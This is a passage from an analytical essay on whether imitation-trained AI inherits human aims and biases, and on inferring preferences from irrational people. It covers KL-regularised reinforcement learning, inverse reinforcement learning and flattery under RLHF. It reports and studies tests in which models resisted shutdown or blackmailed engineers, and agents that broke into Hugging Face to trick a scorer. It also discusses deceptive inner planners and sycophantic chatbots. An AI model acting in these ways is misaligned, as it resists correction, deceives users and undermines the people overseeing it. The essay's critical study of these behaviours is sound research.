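Most of this is compatible with what Russell said, because Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, not lesser harms. Billions of people want money and a long life, and this has not led to human extinction. A machine could acquire every goal on Russell's list, blackmail an engineer and still be an excellent imitation of a human, because some humans commit blackmail.

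The argument is also weaker in situations that no human has faced. Nobody has run as a million copies, or learned that a newer version of themselves will replace them. There are no records of what a person would do in those circumstances, so it is unclear what a good imitation would be.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one of them, David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would". A machine that prefers simple explanations might therefore learn the first from human examples, and the best way to achieve almost anything might begin with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all its data. Since people plainly do not plan perfectly, a machine able to take over the world should be able to tell a human plan from an optimal one.

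On this view, human irrationality is a safeguard, because the mistakes in the data are evidence that people are not optimisers. But language models don't always learn this from the data. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that people would gamble more rationally than they do. Expecting people to gamble sensibly is very different from expecting them to plan world domination, though, and GPT-4o was not trained purely to imitate people.

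Another argument comes from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it in the expected way, by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody arranges it. Even then, the machine would be imitating a human author, and human authors do not know how to take over the world, so its plan would fail even if it were connected to the internet.

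This reply works for world conquest but not for smaller crimes, which human authors describe in enough detail to follow. It also depends on an imitator staying near human ability. The chess models that outplayed the people they learned from are a small exception.

A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues inspired a more technical objection. A planner with its own goals might form inside the network and let the network imitate people faithfully during training, so that training would leave the planner unchanged. After deployment, the planner would pursue those goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They say training should therefore gradually replace the planner with something simpler that always approves. They admit that the argument is not decisive, because it depends on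 how engineers design the network.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument does not cover systems that receive further reinforcement learning aimed at long-term results. They call for restrictions on long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Today's leading language models fall somewhere between pure imitators and these agents.

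Developers often try to keep the benefits of imitation by penalising a system for moving too far from the original imitator. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a)/β(a)], summed over every action a,

where π is the new policy and β is the imitator's. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy often does things that the imitator almost never does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a group that includes Hutter and Russell, showed why this can fail.

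Suppose a careful employee would never delete the security logs. The imitator was trained on too little of the employee's work to rule out deletion, so it gives it a probability of 1%. This is a small prediction error, which raises the cross-entropy by only about 0.01. But if a new system is penalized for departing from the imitator, it can delete the logs 1% of the time without penalty, because it matches the imitator exactly. Deleting them every time incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward could outweigh. If the penalty were for departing from the actual employee's behavior, it would be infinite in both cases.

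More data helps less than one might hope. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that, like AIXI, gives some weight to every computable explanation and more to shorter ones. One explanation is that the employee behaves normally until some simple, unprecedented event, then does whatever maximises the machine's reward. This fits all the records so far, so the imitator cannot exclude it. If describing this change in behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give this explanation at least about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. The total penalty for acting on it is then at most about 14, however long the machine operates. Extra data raises this limit extremely slowly, because the limit rises only once the simplest new events have occurred and the change must be tied to a more complex one.

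No real system is an ideal imitator. When Cohen and colleagues gave a language model further reinforcement learning, its behaviour was consistent with their theory, and they considered it bad but not catastrophic. They also thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. Their result still undermines the reassurance that a system which starts as a good imitation of a decent person will remain one if developers keep it close to the original.

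### Three explanations for resisting shutdown

In his November talk, Russell cited tests in which models learned that someone might switch them off or replace them. Some models responded by blackmailing the engineer responsible or by interfering with the shutdown. Russell concluded from this that "we know for a fact that they have very strong self-preservation instinct." The behaviour is well documented, but calling it an instinct is an interpretation, and there are at least two others.

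Russell interprets models as having inherited a human drive to survive. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) makes the weaker claim that they repeat human talk about survival without having the drive. It reports that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and calls the result "a simulation of ours". Models may also be partly imitating fictional machines, since their training text includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives.

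*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment showing that training on examples can pass on this attitude. Researchers trained models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth protecting. One answer to "Are you alive?" said the model was not biologically alive but that replacing it would lose unfinished work. The trained models then argued for their own continuation in new conversations. The effect was strongest when the examples gave the model a personal stake, and weaker when they recommended continuation only for practical reasons, as Russell's point about indexical goals would suggest. But the researchers chose their examples to produce the attitude, and ordinary training text is far more varied. In the example they describe in detail, the model also argued its case without refusing or deceiving anyone.

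The second explanation requires no drive to survive. Suppose a machine scores 10 points for finishing a job, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 7, but rises to 10 if it disables the switch. Survival matters here only because it lets the machine finish the job, which is why self-preservation is called an instrumental goal. Because self-preservation helps with almost any job, it may appear in machines with very different final goals. Bengio and colleagues, despite their worries about imitation, consider this the main reason to expect self-preservation in AI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) also attributes the behaviour to the incentives a machine faces, not to "an inner will to continue existing".

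An agent will not necessarily pursue something that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. If the machine in the example lost 4 points for disobeying its operators, disabling the switch would be worth only 6 points, so it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad concludes that the usual arguments do not show that machines would seek power to a catastrophic degree. His bank example also suggests a benefit of imitation, since a machine that copied people might copy their scruples.

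The third explanation is that the instructions were unclear. A model told to finish a set of problems, then warned of a coming shutdown, has to guess which instruction takes priority. It may treat the warning as part of the puzzle. In one such test, resistance fell sharply when researchers stated plainly that allowing the shutdown came first. If an inherited drive was present, it was weaker than the tendency to follow clear instructions.

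*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two of the main studies and rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. In one, models sometimes justified their actions by the organisation's interests instead of their own, and the scenario gave them no way to protect their goal except a harmful act. In the other, the behaviour became much less common when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. The review concludes that role-playing and instruction-following remain possible explanations. The tests therefore don't justify the certainty of Russell's "we know for a fact".

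### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different behaviour when researchers change the test.

| Change | Inherited drive | Means to a goal | Unclear instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replacement will do the job equally well | Still resists | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| The job is already finished | Still resists | Accepts, unless it has other goals | Accepts |
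| Instructions put shutdown first | Resists if the drive is strong enough | Resists if training gave it a stronger goal | Accepts |
| Training text contains no talk of survival | Resists less | No change | No change |
| No reinforcement learning after imitation | Still resists | Probably resists less | No clear prediction |

The first change is especially informative because, in the earlier calculation, a machine that cares only about the job gains nothing by disabling the switch if its replacement is just as likely to finish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test. When models played the system already in use, they tended to prefer themselves to a slightly better replacement, though some accepted the replacement as the gap widened. When they played the replacement, most preferred themselves if they had any advantage.

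The models judged the same small improvement differently when they changed sides, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how well the job was done. It looks more like the human habit of applying stricter standards to a rival. Some caution about replacing a working system is sensible, but it should not depend on which of the two systems is judging. The models may also have been playing a role by arguing for the side they were given.

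An incident in July 2026 suggests a different answer. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' written reasoning and published their findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some ended their own runs to get information about the scorer for the others.

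An agent with a strong wish to survive would presumably avoid that last step, although ending one run may mean little to a system with many copies. One would expect reinforcement learning to produce a preoccupation with scores. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that has tested whether models resist shutdown, have suggested a similar origin for that resistance. Training on mathematics and coding may teach models to work around anything that keeps them from finishing a task, including an instruction to stop.

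Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an action, so it cannot settle the question by itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents by asking which "motives" were behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Only developers can make the last two changes in the table, because outsiders can rewrite a prompt but cannot retrain a leading model on different text.

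### Impulsive and conflicting aims

Russell's list describes people who know what they want. But people also lose their tempers, change their minds and act against their own plans, and a machine trained to imitate them could acquire these tendencies too.

Present bias would make a machine's promises unreliable. Suppose resisting shutdown brings an immediate benefit of 10 and a later loss of trust worth 12. If researchers asked the day before, a machine that copied the bias described earlier, with β = 0.8, would weigh a benefit of 8 against a loss of 9.6 and say that it intended to comply. At the moment of shutdown, it would weigh 10 against 9.6 and resist. Its earlier answer would have been sincere, so a test for deception would not reveal the problem.

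Anger could produce harm that serves no goal. An employee who has just been dismissed may send a vicious email that gains them nothing. The instrumental explanation predicts that a machine will stop resisting shutdown once resistance is useless, while a machine that had copied human spite might continue. Researchers could test this by making clear to the model that it cannot prevent the shutdown.

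Copying many people adds conflicts between their aims. Chawla and colleagues explained models' circular preferences as the result of mixing several rankings, and mixing personas could affect goals in a similar way. If 5% of the people in a model's training data would sabotage their replacement, a model that imitated them in proportion would do so in about one case in 20. Such a machine may be bad at carrying out a long plan against anyone. It is also hard to test, since 20 test runs are quite likely to miss a fault that will appear thousands of times in use.

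Choosing the most common response would remove many of the rarer aims, just as it removes scattered errors in chess. It would not remove aims that nearly everyone shares, such as staying alive.

Some human weaknesses limit the damage human aims can do. Cohen and Hutter describe human planning as "a bit lazy", and people often give up, get bored or decide they have enough. Reinforcement learning works against these habits, because an agent that gives up early usually gets less reward. It could therefore make a machine more persistent without removing an aim the machine had learned from people.

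## Can a machine work out what irrational people want?

In reward inference, a machine treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want and then looks for a better way to get it. If someone takes a wrong turning on the way to the station, a robot that infers their destination can take the right road instead of copying the mistake. But the wrong turning is also evidence, and a robot that doesn't know it was a mistake may conclude that the person wanted to go that way.

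### From choices to rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the standard form of the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best behaviour under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour that is assumed to be the best possible and searches for a reward function that would make it so.

If the reward depends only on the situation a person is in, there is a simple test for candidate reward functions, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives from Ng and Russell's paper. In every situation s, the person's action a₁ must satisfy

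Σ P(s′|s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every other action a.

Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from there if they keep acting as they usually do. The reward for the current situation drops out because it is the same whatever the person does next.

Suppose a woman always cycles home through the park instead of along the main road. If she chooses rationally, the park must be worth at least as much to her as the road. Values of 5 for the park and 3 for the road fit her behaviour, but so do 500 and 3. Values of 0 and 0 also fit, since any choice is rational for someone who values neither route. Early algorithms dealt with this ambiguity by looking for rewards that made the observed behaviour score much higher than the alternatives.

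A machine can sometimes perform a task well without learning the exact reward function behind it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert it watches, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for a robot learning from someone who does the task well, but much less useful when the person does it badly.

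### Allowing for random errors

If the cyclist takes the main road even once, the strict test rejects every reward function that puts the park ahead. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often instead of always choosing the best one. In this noisy-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summed over every available action a′.

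Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, including whatever follows. The number β, which is unrelated to the β in the earlier model of present bias, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1, a person chooses the better one half the time when β = 0, 73% of the time when β = 1, and 95% of the time when β = 3. As β grows, the chance of choosing the worse option approaches zero.

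The formula also lets an observer estimate how strongly someone prefers one option. With β = 1, a cyclist who chooses the park 88% of the time values it 2 units more than the road. A perfectly rational cyclist would take the park every time, whether it was better by 2 units or 200, so an observer couldn't tell from those choices how strong the preference was.

Economists reached the same formula from a different interpretation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists attribute the apparent randomness to factors the observer cannot see. The cyclist may take the main road on Tuesdays because she needs to buy milk. On this reading she makes no errors, and the 73% reflects the observer's ignorance. Both readings give the same probabilities, so the observer cannot tell from choices alone whether a person made a mistake or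 had a reason.

The method can work very well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. This is probably a favourable case, because most people know where they are going and roughly how to get there.

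### A systematic error looks like a preference

Suppose someone can choose between a reward now that is worth 6 to them and a later one worth 10. At the moment of choice, present bias halves the later reward's value to 5. With β = 1, they choose the immediate reward 73% of the time. Without the bias, they would choose it less than 2% of the time.

An observer who assumes that the person is noisy-rational infers from the 73% that "now" is better by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. It is actually worse by 4. More data makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer, because the margin of error shrinks from about 0.44 either way after 100 choices to about 0.04 after 10,000.

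The observer could detect the problem by also watching the person choose a day in advance. Both rewards are then in the future, so the bias halves both and the person compares 3 with 5. The person picks the later reward 88% of the time. No fixed pair of values fits both sets of choices, so the observer can tell that something is wrong with the model. But the observer still has to decide which set reflects what the person wants. Impatience may distort the choice on the day, or the person may really enjoy an immediate treat more and forget this when planning ahead.

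Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine that knows only about present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and create more late-night work for the student.

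### Why simplicity does not separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine cannot work out a person's biases from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into actions and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing more to learn by watching.

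Even then, any goal is consistent with the observed behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour anyway. If the machine has no other information, then whatever it does to help, under some possible goal its loss is at least half the worst loss it could have caused.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not help, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Suppose the person in the example makes no random errors and always takes the immediate reward. The first three pairs of goal and planner below come from Armstrong and Mindermann, and the fourth is the one most people would give.

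| Goal | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters: every action scores 0 | Follows fixed habits, whatever the goal | Anything will do |
| Do exactly what I do: 1 for each action I take, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | Help the person carry on as before |
| Avoid exactly what I do: −1 for each action I take, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Stop the person doing what they do |
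| The rewards are worth 6 and 10 | Halves later rewards, then takes the larger | Help the person wait |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure each pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its goal yields the person's policy, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The first three pairs each add only a few lines to that program, so they are all close to the minimum length.

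The sensible pair probably needs a longer description, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The Allais paradox showed that careful people can disagree about whether the same choices are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that the sensible pair is longer, and call this a conjecture. The conjecture matters because if the sensible pair were even 20 bits shorter than the absurd ones, a simplicity rule like Legg and Hutter's would favour it by a million to one.

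The argument is stronger for another absurd pair, which reverses the sensible one. This pair multiplies every reward by −1 and changes the planner to treat every reward as its opposite. The behaviour stays the same, and the description is about as long, because a program that looks for the largest number is no shorter than one that looks for the smallest. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone is pursuing their goals fairly well or pursuing the opposite goals extremely badly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help.

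Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as a case of Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Their result gives the claim practical consequences, because an engineer has to choose the assumption and write it into the machine.

### Which assumptions help

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A machine needs some of these assumptions too, and researchers have proposed several.

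Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This prevents the machine from explaining every choice with a new bias, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because someone could consistently pursue the opposite of their goals. The machine needs a further assumption, and they test two candidates.

One assumption is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want. This excludes the reversed planner and the planner that ignores its goal. It does not exclude the goal "do exactly what I do", since a person with that goal is perfectly rational. In their experiments, Shah and colleagues also required rewards to depend on where someone was, not on which action they took, which rules out such a goal.

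The other assumption is that the machine knows what the person wants in some cases. Suppose it knows that the immediate reward in the example is worth 6 and the later one 10. A person who takes "now" 73% of the time must feel a difference of 1, so the later reward must feel like 5, and the machine learns that the bias halves later rewards. If the same person then splits evenly between an immediate reward worth 3 and an unknown later one, the later one must be worth 6, although an observer who ignored the bias would have said 3.

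It is hard to find out what the known rewards are. Asking people is the natural method, but their answers vary too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

Looking inside the decision-maker could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand beats hers, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. She calls his bet. She might want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that she will probably lose. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. A program that decided by the cards would look different inside from one that decided by Bob's behaviour. But to read a brain this way, someone would first have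 to know which parts of it represent cards and which represent Bob.

### Trying to learn the biases

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated people so that they knew the true rewards. Twelve kinds of simulated person moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal. The others had a bias (short-sightedness, overconfidence, underconfidence or present bias), made random errors, or both. A neural network learned how they planned and then inferred what they wanted. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

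| What the observer assumed | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is noisy-rational | 80% |
| Nothing about the planner, but some rewards are known | 90% |
| The planner is close to optimal, and the data can correct it | 86% |
| Nothing about the planner, and no rewards are known | 3% |

The result in the last row is what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. That method was almost useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted, even though it was better at predicting what the demonstrator would do. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of the moves on grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the method that began by assuming near-optimal planning. An engineer who tested the methods only on their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

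Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their own approach, which uses a neural network as an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planner for the optimal demonstrator, the score rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that imprecise planning loses much more accuracy than learning the biases gains. Their full results are more favorable to the approach. The exact planner averaged only 72% across all twelve demonstrators, because it scored about 9% with some that made random errors. Real people make random errors, so the neural network may be the better choice for them. However, all the demonstrators were simple programs, and each kept the same bias across thousands of grids.

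### What a wrong model does, and what a right one can reveal

The observers in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) had no such trouble with planning, because most of the experiments were small enough for exact calculation. Chan and colleagues started from the standard equation for the value of an action, which adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and changed one part at a time. Changing the probabilities produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimate their control over events. Changing the weight on the future produced several kinds of short-sightedness. They then compared observers who knew the actual bias with observers who assumed noisy rationality.

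The wrong assumption was often worse than making no inference at all. In the example with the two rewards, suppose an observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the later reward is better by 4, which is true, or the immediate one is better by 1. The person then takes "now" seven times out of ten. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will give the true hypothesis less than one chance in a billion, while one who ignored the person's choices would still give it an even chance.

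Knowing the bias approximately is much better than not knowing it at all. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. In the running example, suppose the observer knows that the immediate reward is worth 6 and that the person undervalues later rewards, but has to guess by how much.

| Assumed fraction of the later reward that the person feels | Inferred value of the later reward | Conclusion |
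|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 5 | "Now" is better by 1 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | "Later" is better by 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 | "Later" is better by 2.3 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 10 | "Later" is better by 4 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | "Later" is better by 6.5 |

Every guess of at least this much bias identifies the better reward, though the estimates of its value vary a lot.

More surprisingly, Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they cared much about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by going off the road if they cared a lot. The observer began with four equally likely sets of preferences. Watching the short-sighted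 driver reduced the observer's uncertainty to that of a choice between two equally likely sets, while watching the far-sighted driver barely reduced it.

In Chan and colleagues' tests on small random problems, every type of irrationality except one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about a person's reward function than perfect rationality did. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But the people in these tests were simulated, and the finding assumes an observer that knows their bias exactly. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function to check the inferences against. Their results for observers that assumed noisy rationality show that inference can suffer when the assumed bias is wrong.

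A machine can sometimes estimate the strength of a known type of bias from behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook cones, ice and parked cars, then tried to recover those tendencies from 125 journeys by each driver. They recovered the bias about cones more accurately than the bias about parked cars. Hitting a cone loses only a tenth as many points as hitting a parked car, so whether a driver notices a cone depends largely on habit. Nearly every driver pays attention to parked cars, so their driving rarely reveals a habit of noticing or overlooking them. A bad habit that doesn't show on ordinary journeys could still matter on an unusual one, when the driver has too much else to watch.

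### People who are still learning what they want

The methods described so far treat a person's planner as fixed, but people improve with practice. Someone new to a film service may try comedies, westerns and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices are poor evidence of their tastes, and a machine that weighs every choice equally will be slow to infer that they like thrillers.

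*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Russell and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can recover in such cases. The first case is a person who is still learning, and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. A machine can find the best option for this person with a simple rule, which is to predict that they want whatever they chose last time. If the person's bad choices add up to a loss of 40 points over 1,000 films, a machine that always recommends the previous choice loses at most 41 points.

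The same observer cannot, in general, learn how good the other options are. Once the viewer has settled on thrillers, they may never watch another comedy, so the machine cannot tell whether they find comedies slightly worse or unbearable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of the other options' value, however long it observes. This matters once the viewer runs out of thrillers and has to watch something else.

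Their second learner is noisy-rational, and the learner's estimates become accurate over time. The learner still chooses a comedy now and then, and the frequency shows how close comedies come to thrillers in value. Counting the choices is enough to recover the differences in value. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, a person who makes known errors is more informative than one who always picks the best option.

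Both results depend on the person eventually learning what is good for them, but present bias does not necessarily fade with practice, and some biases interfere with learning.

### Biases that watching cannot detect

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. A person repeatedly chooses among several options, and each choice succeeds or fails. The machine sees which option the person picks, but not whether it succeeds.

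Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants, one that serves a good meal 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time, and remembers half of the bad meals as good. To this diner, the restaurants seem to serve good meals 80% and 70% of the time. An unbiased diner in a town where the restaurants really are that good would make each choice with exactly the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone who sees only the choices can do no better than a coin toss at telling the two diners apart, however many meals they observe.

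In this example the failure is fairly harmless, because the diner still ranks the restaurants correctly. But the proof also covers a diner who remembers every good meal as bad and every bad meal as good. That diner seeks out the worse restaurant, believing it is better, much like the reversed planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The result depends on hiding the outcomes from the machine. A machine that could read other customers' reviews would have some evidence of which town it was in.

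Confirmation bias is more damaging because it grows with confidence. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the surer someone is that an option is good, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. For example, a person might notice 25% of failures when they rate an option's chance of success at 50%, but only 1% when they rate it at 90%. Such a person has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever while growing more certain of it. The film viewer's rule, which recommends whatever the person chose last, would then recommend that option forever too.

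Biechy and colleagues show that a machine can detect confirmation bias with a test, but they leave open whether it could do so just by watching. In the test, the machine makes the person's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives the option up, while someone with strong confirmation bias barely notices the failures and keeps choosing it. They calculate how many failures the machine needs to reach any given level of accuracy.

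The test works only if the person is already very confident and the machine knows what an unbiased person with the same beliefs would do. It also fails for some fixed biases. For example, someone who overlooks successes but sees every failure will react to a run of failures just as an unbiased person would. A machine also needs a good reason to deliberately spoil someone's choices in order to understand that person. Biechy and colleagues describe a gentler version that never overrides what the person chooses.

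### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models usually infer what people want from ratings instead of from everyday behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these judgements and then train the language model to score highly on it. The usual formula is the noisy-rational one with two options:

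P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the inferred reward. It treats disagreement between raters as random error. If 73% of raters prefer A, the formula makes A better by 1, whether those raters know the subject or share a misconception about it.

Raters can also go wrong by misjudging the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that judgement may follow the cliff road imperfectly and go over the edge.

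Suppose a safe arrival by the cliff road is worth 1, a fall is worth −1, and the inland road is worth 0. A rater who expects the car to succeed 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8. If the car actually succeeds 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2. The label is wrong only because of the rater's false belief about the car.

In an experiment with human raters, Dandekar and colleagues found that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, training usually worked best when raters' beliefs were close to what the agent could achieve after training, and the agent often turned out worse when raters assumed it was perfect. Developers could therefore improve the data by telling raters what a system can and cannot do, which is easier than correcting a bias.

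### Flattery

Chatbots that flatter their users are the clearest case of this problem in widely used systems. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan. An honest reply is worth 3 to them, and a flattering one is worth 1 because it leaves out the plan's main fault. But praise is pleasant, so the flattering reply feels as if it is worth 3.5 when the user rates it. By the noisy-rational formula, users will prefer the flattering reply 62% of the time. The reward model will then score the flattering reply 0.5 higher than the honest one, although it is actually worth 2 less.

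Training can make this much worse. A language model that copied the raters' preferences in proportion would flatter 62% of the time, but one trained to earn the highest possible score would flatter every time unless something else in its training prevented it. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the bias is systematic.

OpenAI ran into this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it made several changes at once, so the incident does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It still fits the calculation, because the thumbs-up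 ratings expressed real preferences and OpenAI did not want to keep the model that received more of them.

Flattery can also change the person whose preferences the machine is trying to learn, so that the machine helps produce the behaviour it takes as evidence. Biechy and colleagues describe a loop in which a chatbot agrees with a user's assumptions, the user becomes more confident, and contrary evidence stops reaching them. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

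Someone may rate a flattering reply highly for several reasons. They may believe it is accurate, or they may know it isn't but give in to the pleasure of being flattered. Or they may have wanted encouragement, which is reasonable the night before a job interview. The thumbs-up looks the same in all three cases, but it shows what the person wanted from the reply only in the third.

Asking users to rate the reply again later would help to show whether they wanted accuracy or encouragement. A user who gave it five stars in March but one star in June, after a bank pointed out the fault in the business plan, probably wanted accuracy all along, while a user who is still grateful for the encouragement probably did not. But later ratings are also flawed, because people tend to judge advice by how things turned out. Developers would do better to show the user the missing criticism soon after the first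 rating, before anyone knows whether the business will succeed, and ask which reply they would have preferred.

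## When should a machine defer to a person who makes mistakes?

Whatever method a machine uses to infer what someone wants, it will sometimes receive an instruction that conflicts with its estimate. Either one may be wrong, so the machine will carry out people's mistakes if it always obeys and sometimes overrule people who are right if it always acts on its estimate. In Russell's proposal for AI, whether the machine should defer depends on how uncertain its estimate is and how well the person makes decisions.

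### Three principles and a game

Russell set out the proposal in *Human Compatible* as three principles, which amount to this:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from what people do.

"Preferences" and "what people do" both have broad meanings here. In his 2022 essay, Russell describes preferences as rankings of whole futures, including risky ones, and counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence of them. He intends this approach to replace the standard model of AI.

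The machine serves these preferences without adopting them as its own, so it would fetch coffee for the person and not for itself. Assistance games make the idea precise. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share a single reward, which Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write as

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Here, s is the situation, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value of θ and updates those probabilities as it watches the person act. Both try to maximise the expected total reward.

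This works only if the machine and the person share the reward. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded a building assistant only for its own actions, and warned that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

In an assistance game, the person can teach the machine, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the machine watches someone who behaves as if it were not there. For example, someone might put one cup away slowly to show a robot where the cups go, and the robot can treat this as a lesson instead of concluding that she likes moving slowly. The machine's uncertainty also makes it cautious. Russell reports that it will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know, so it would leave the colour of the sky alone even if nobody had mentioned it.

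### Why an uncertain machine accepts an off switch

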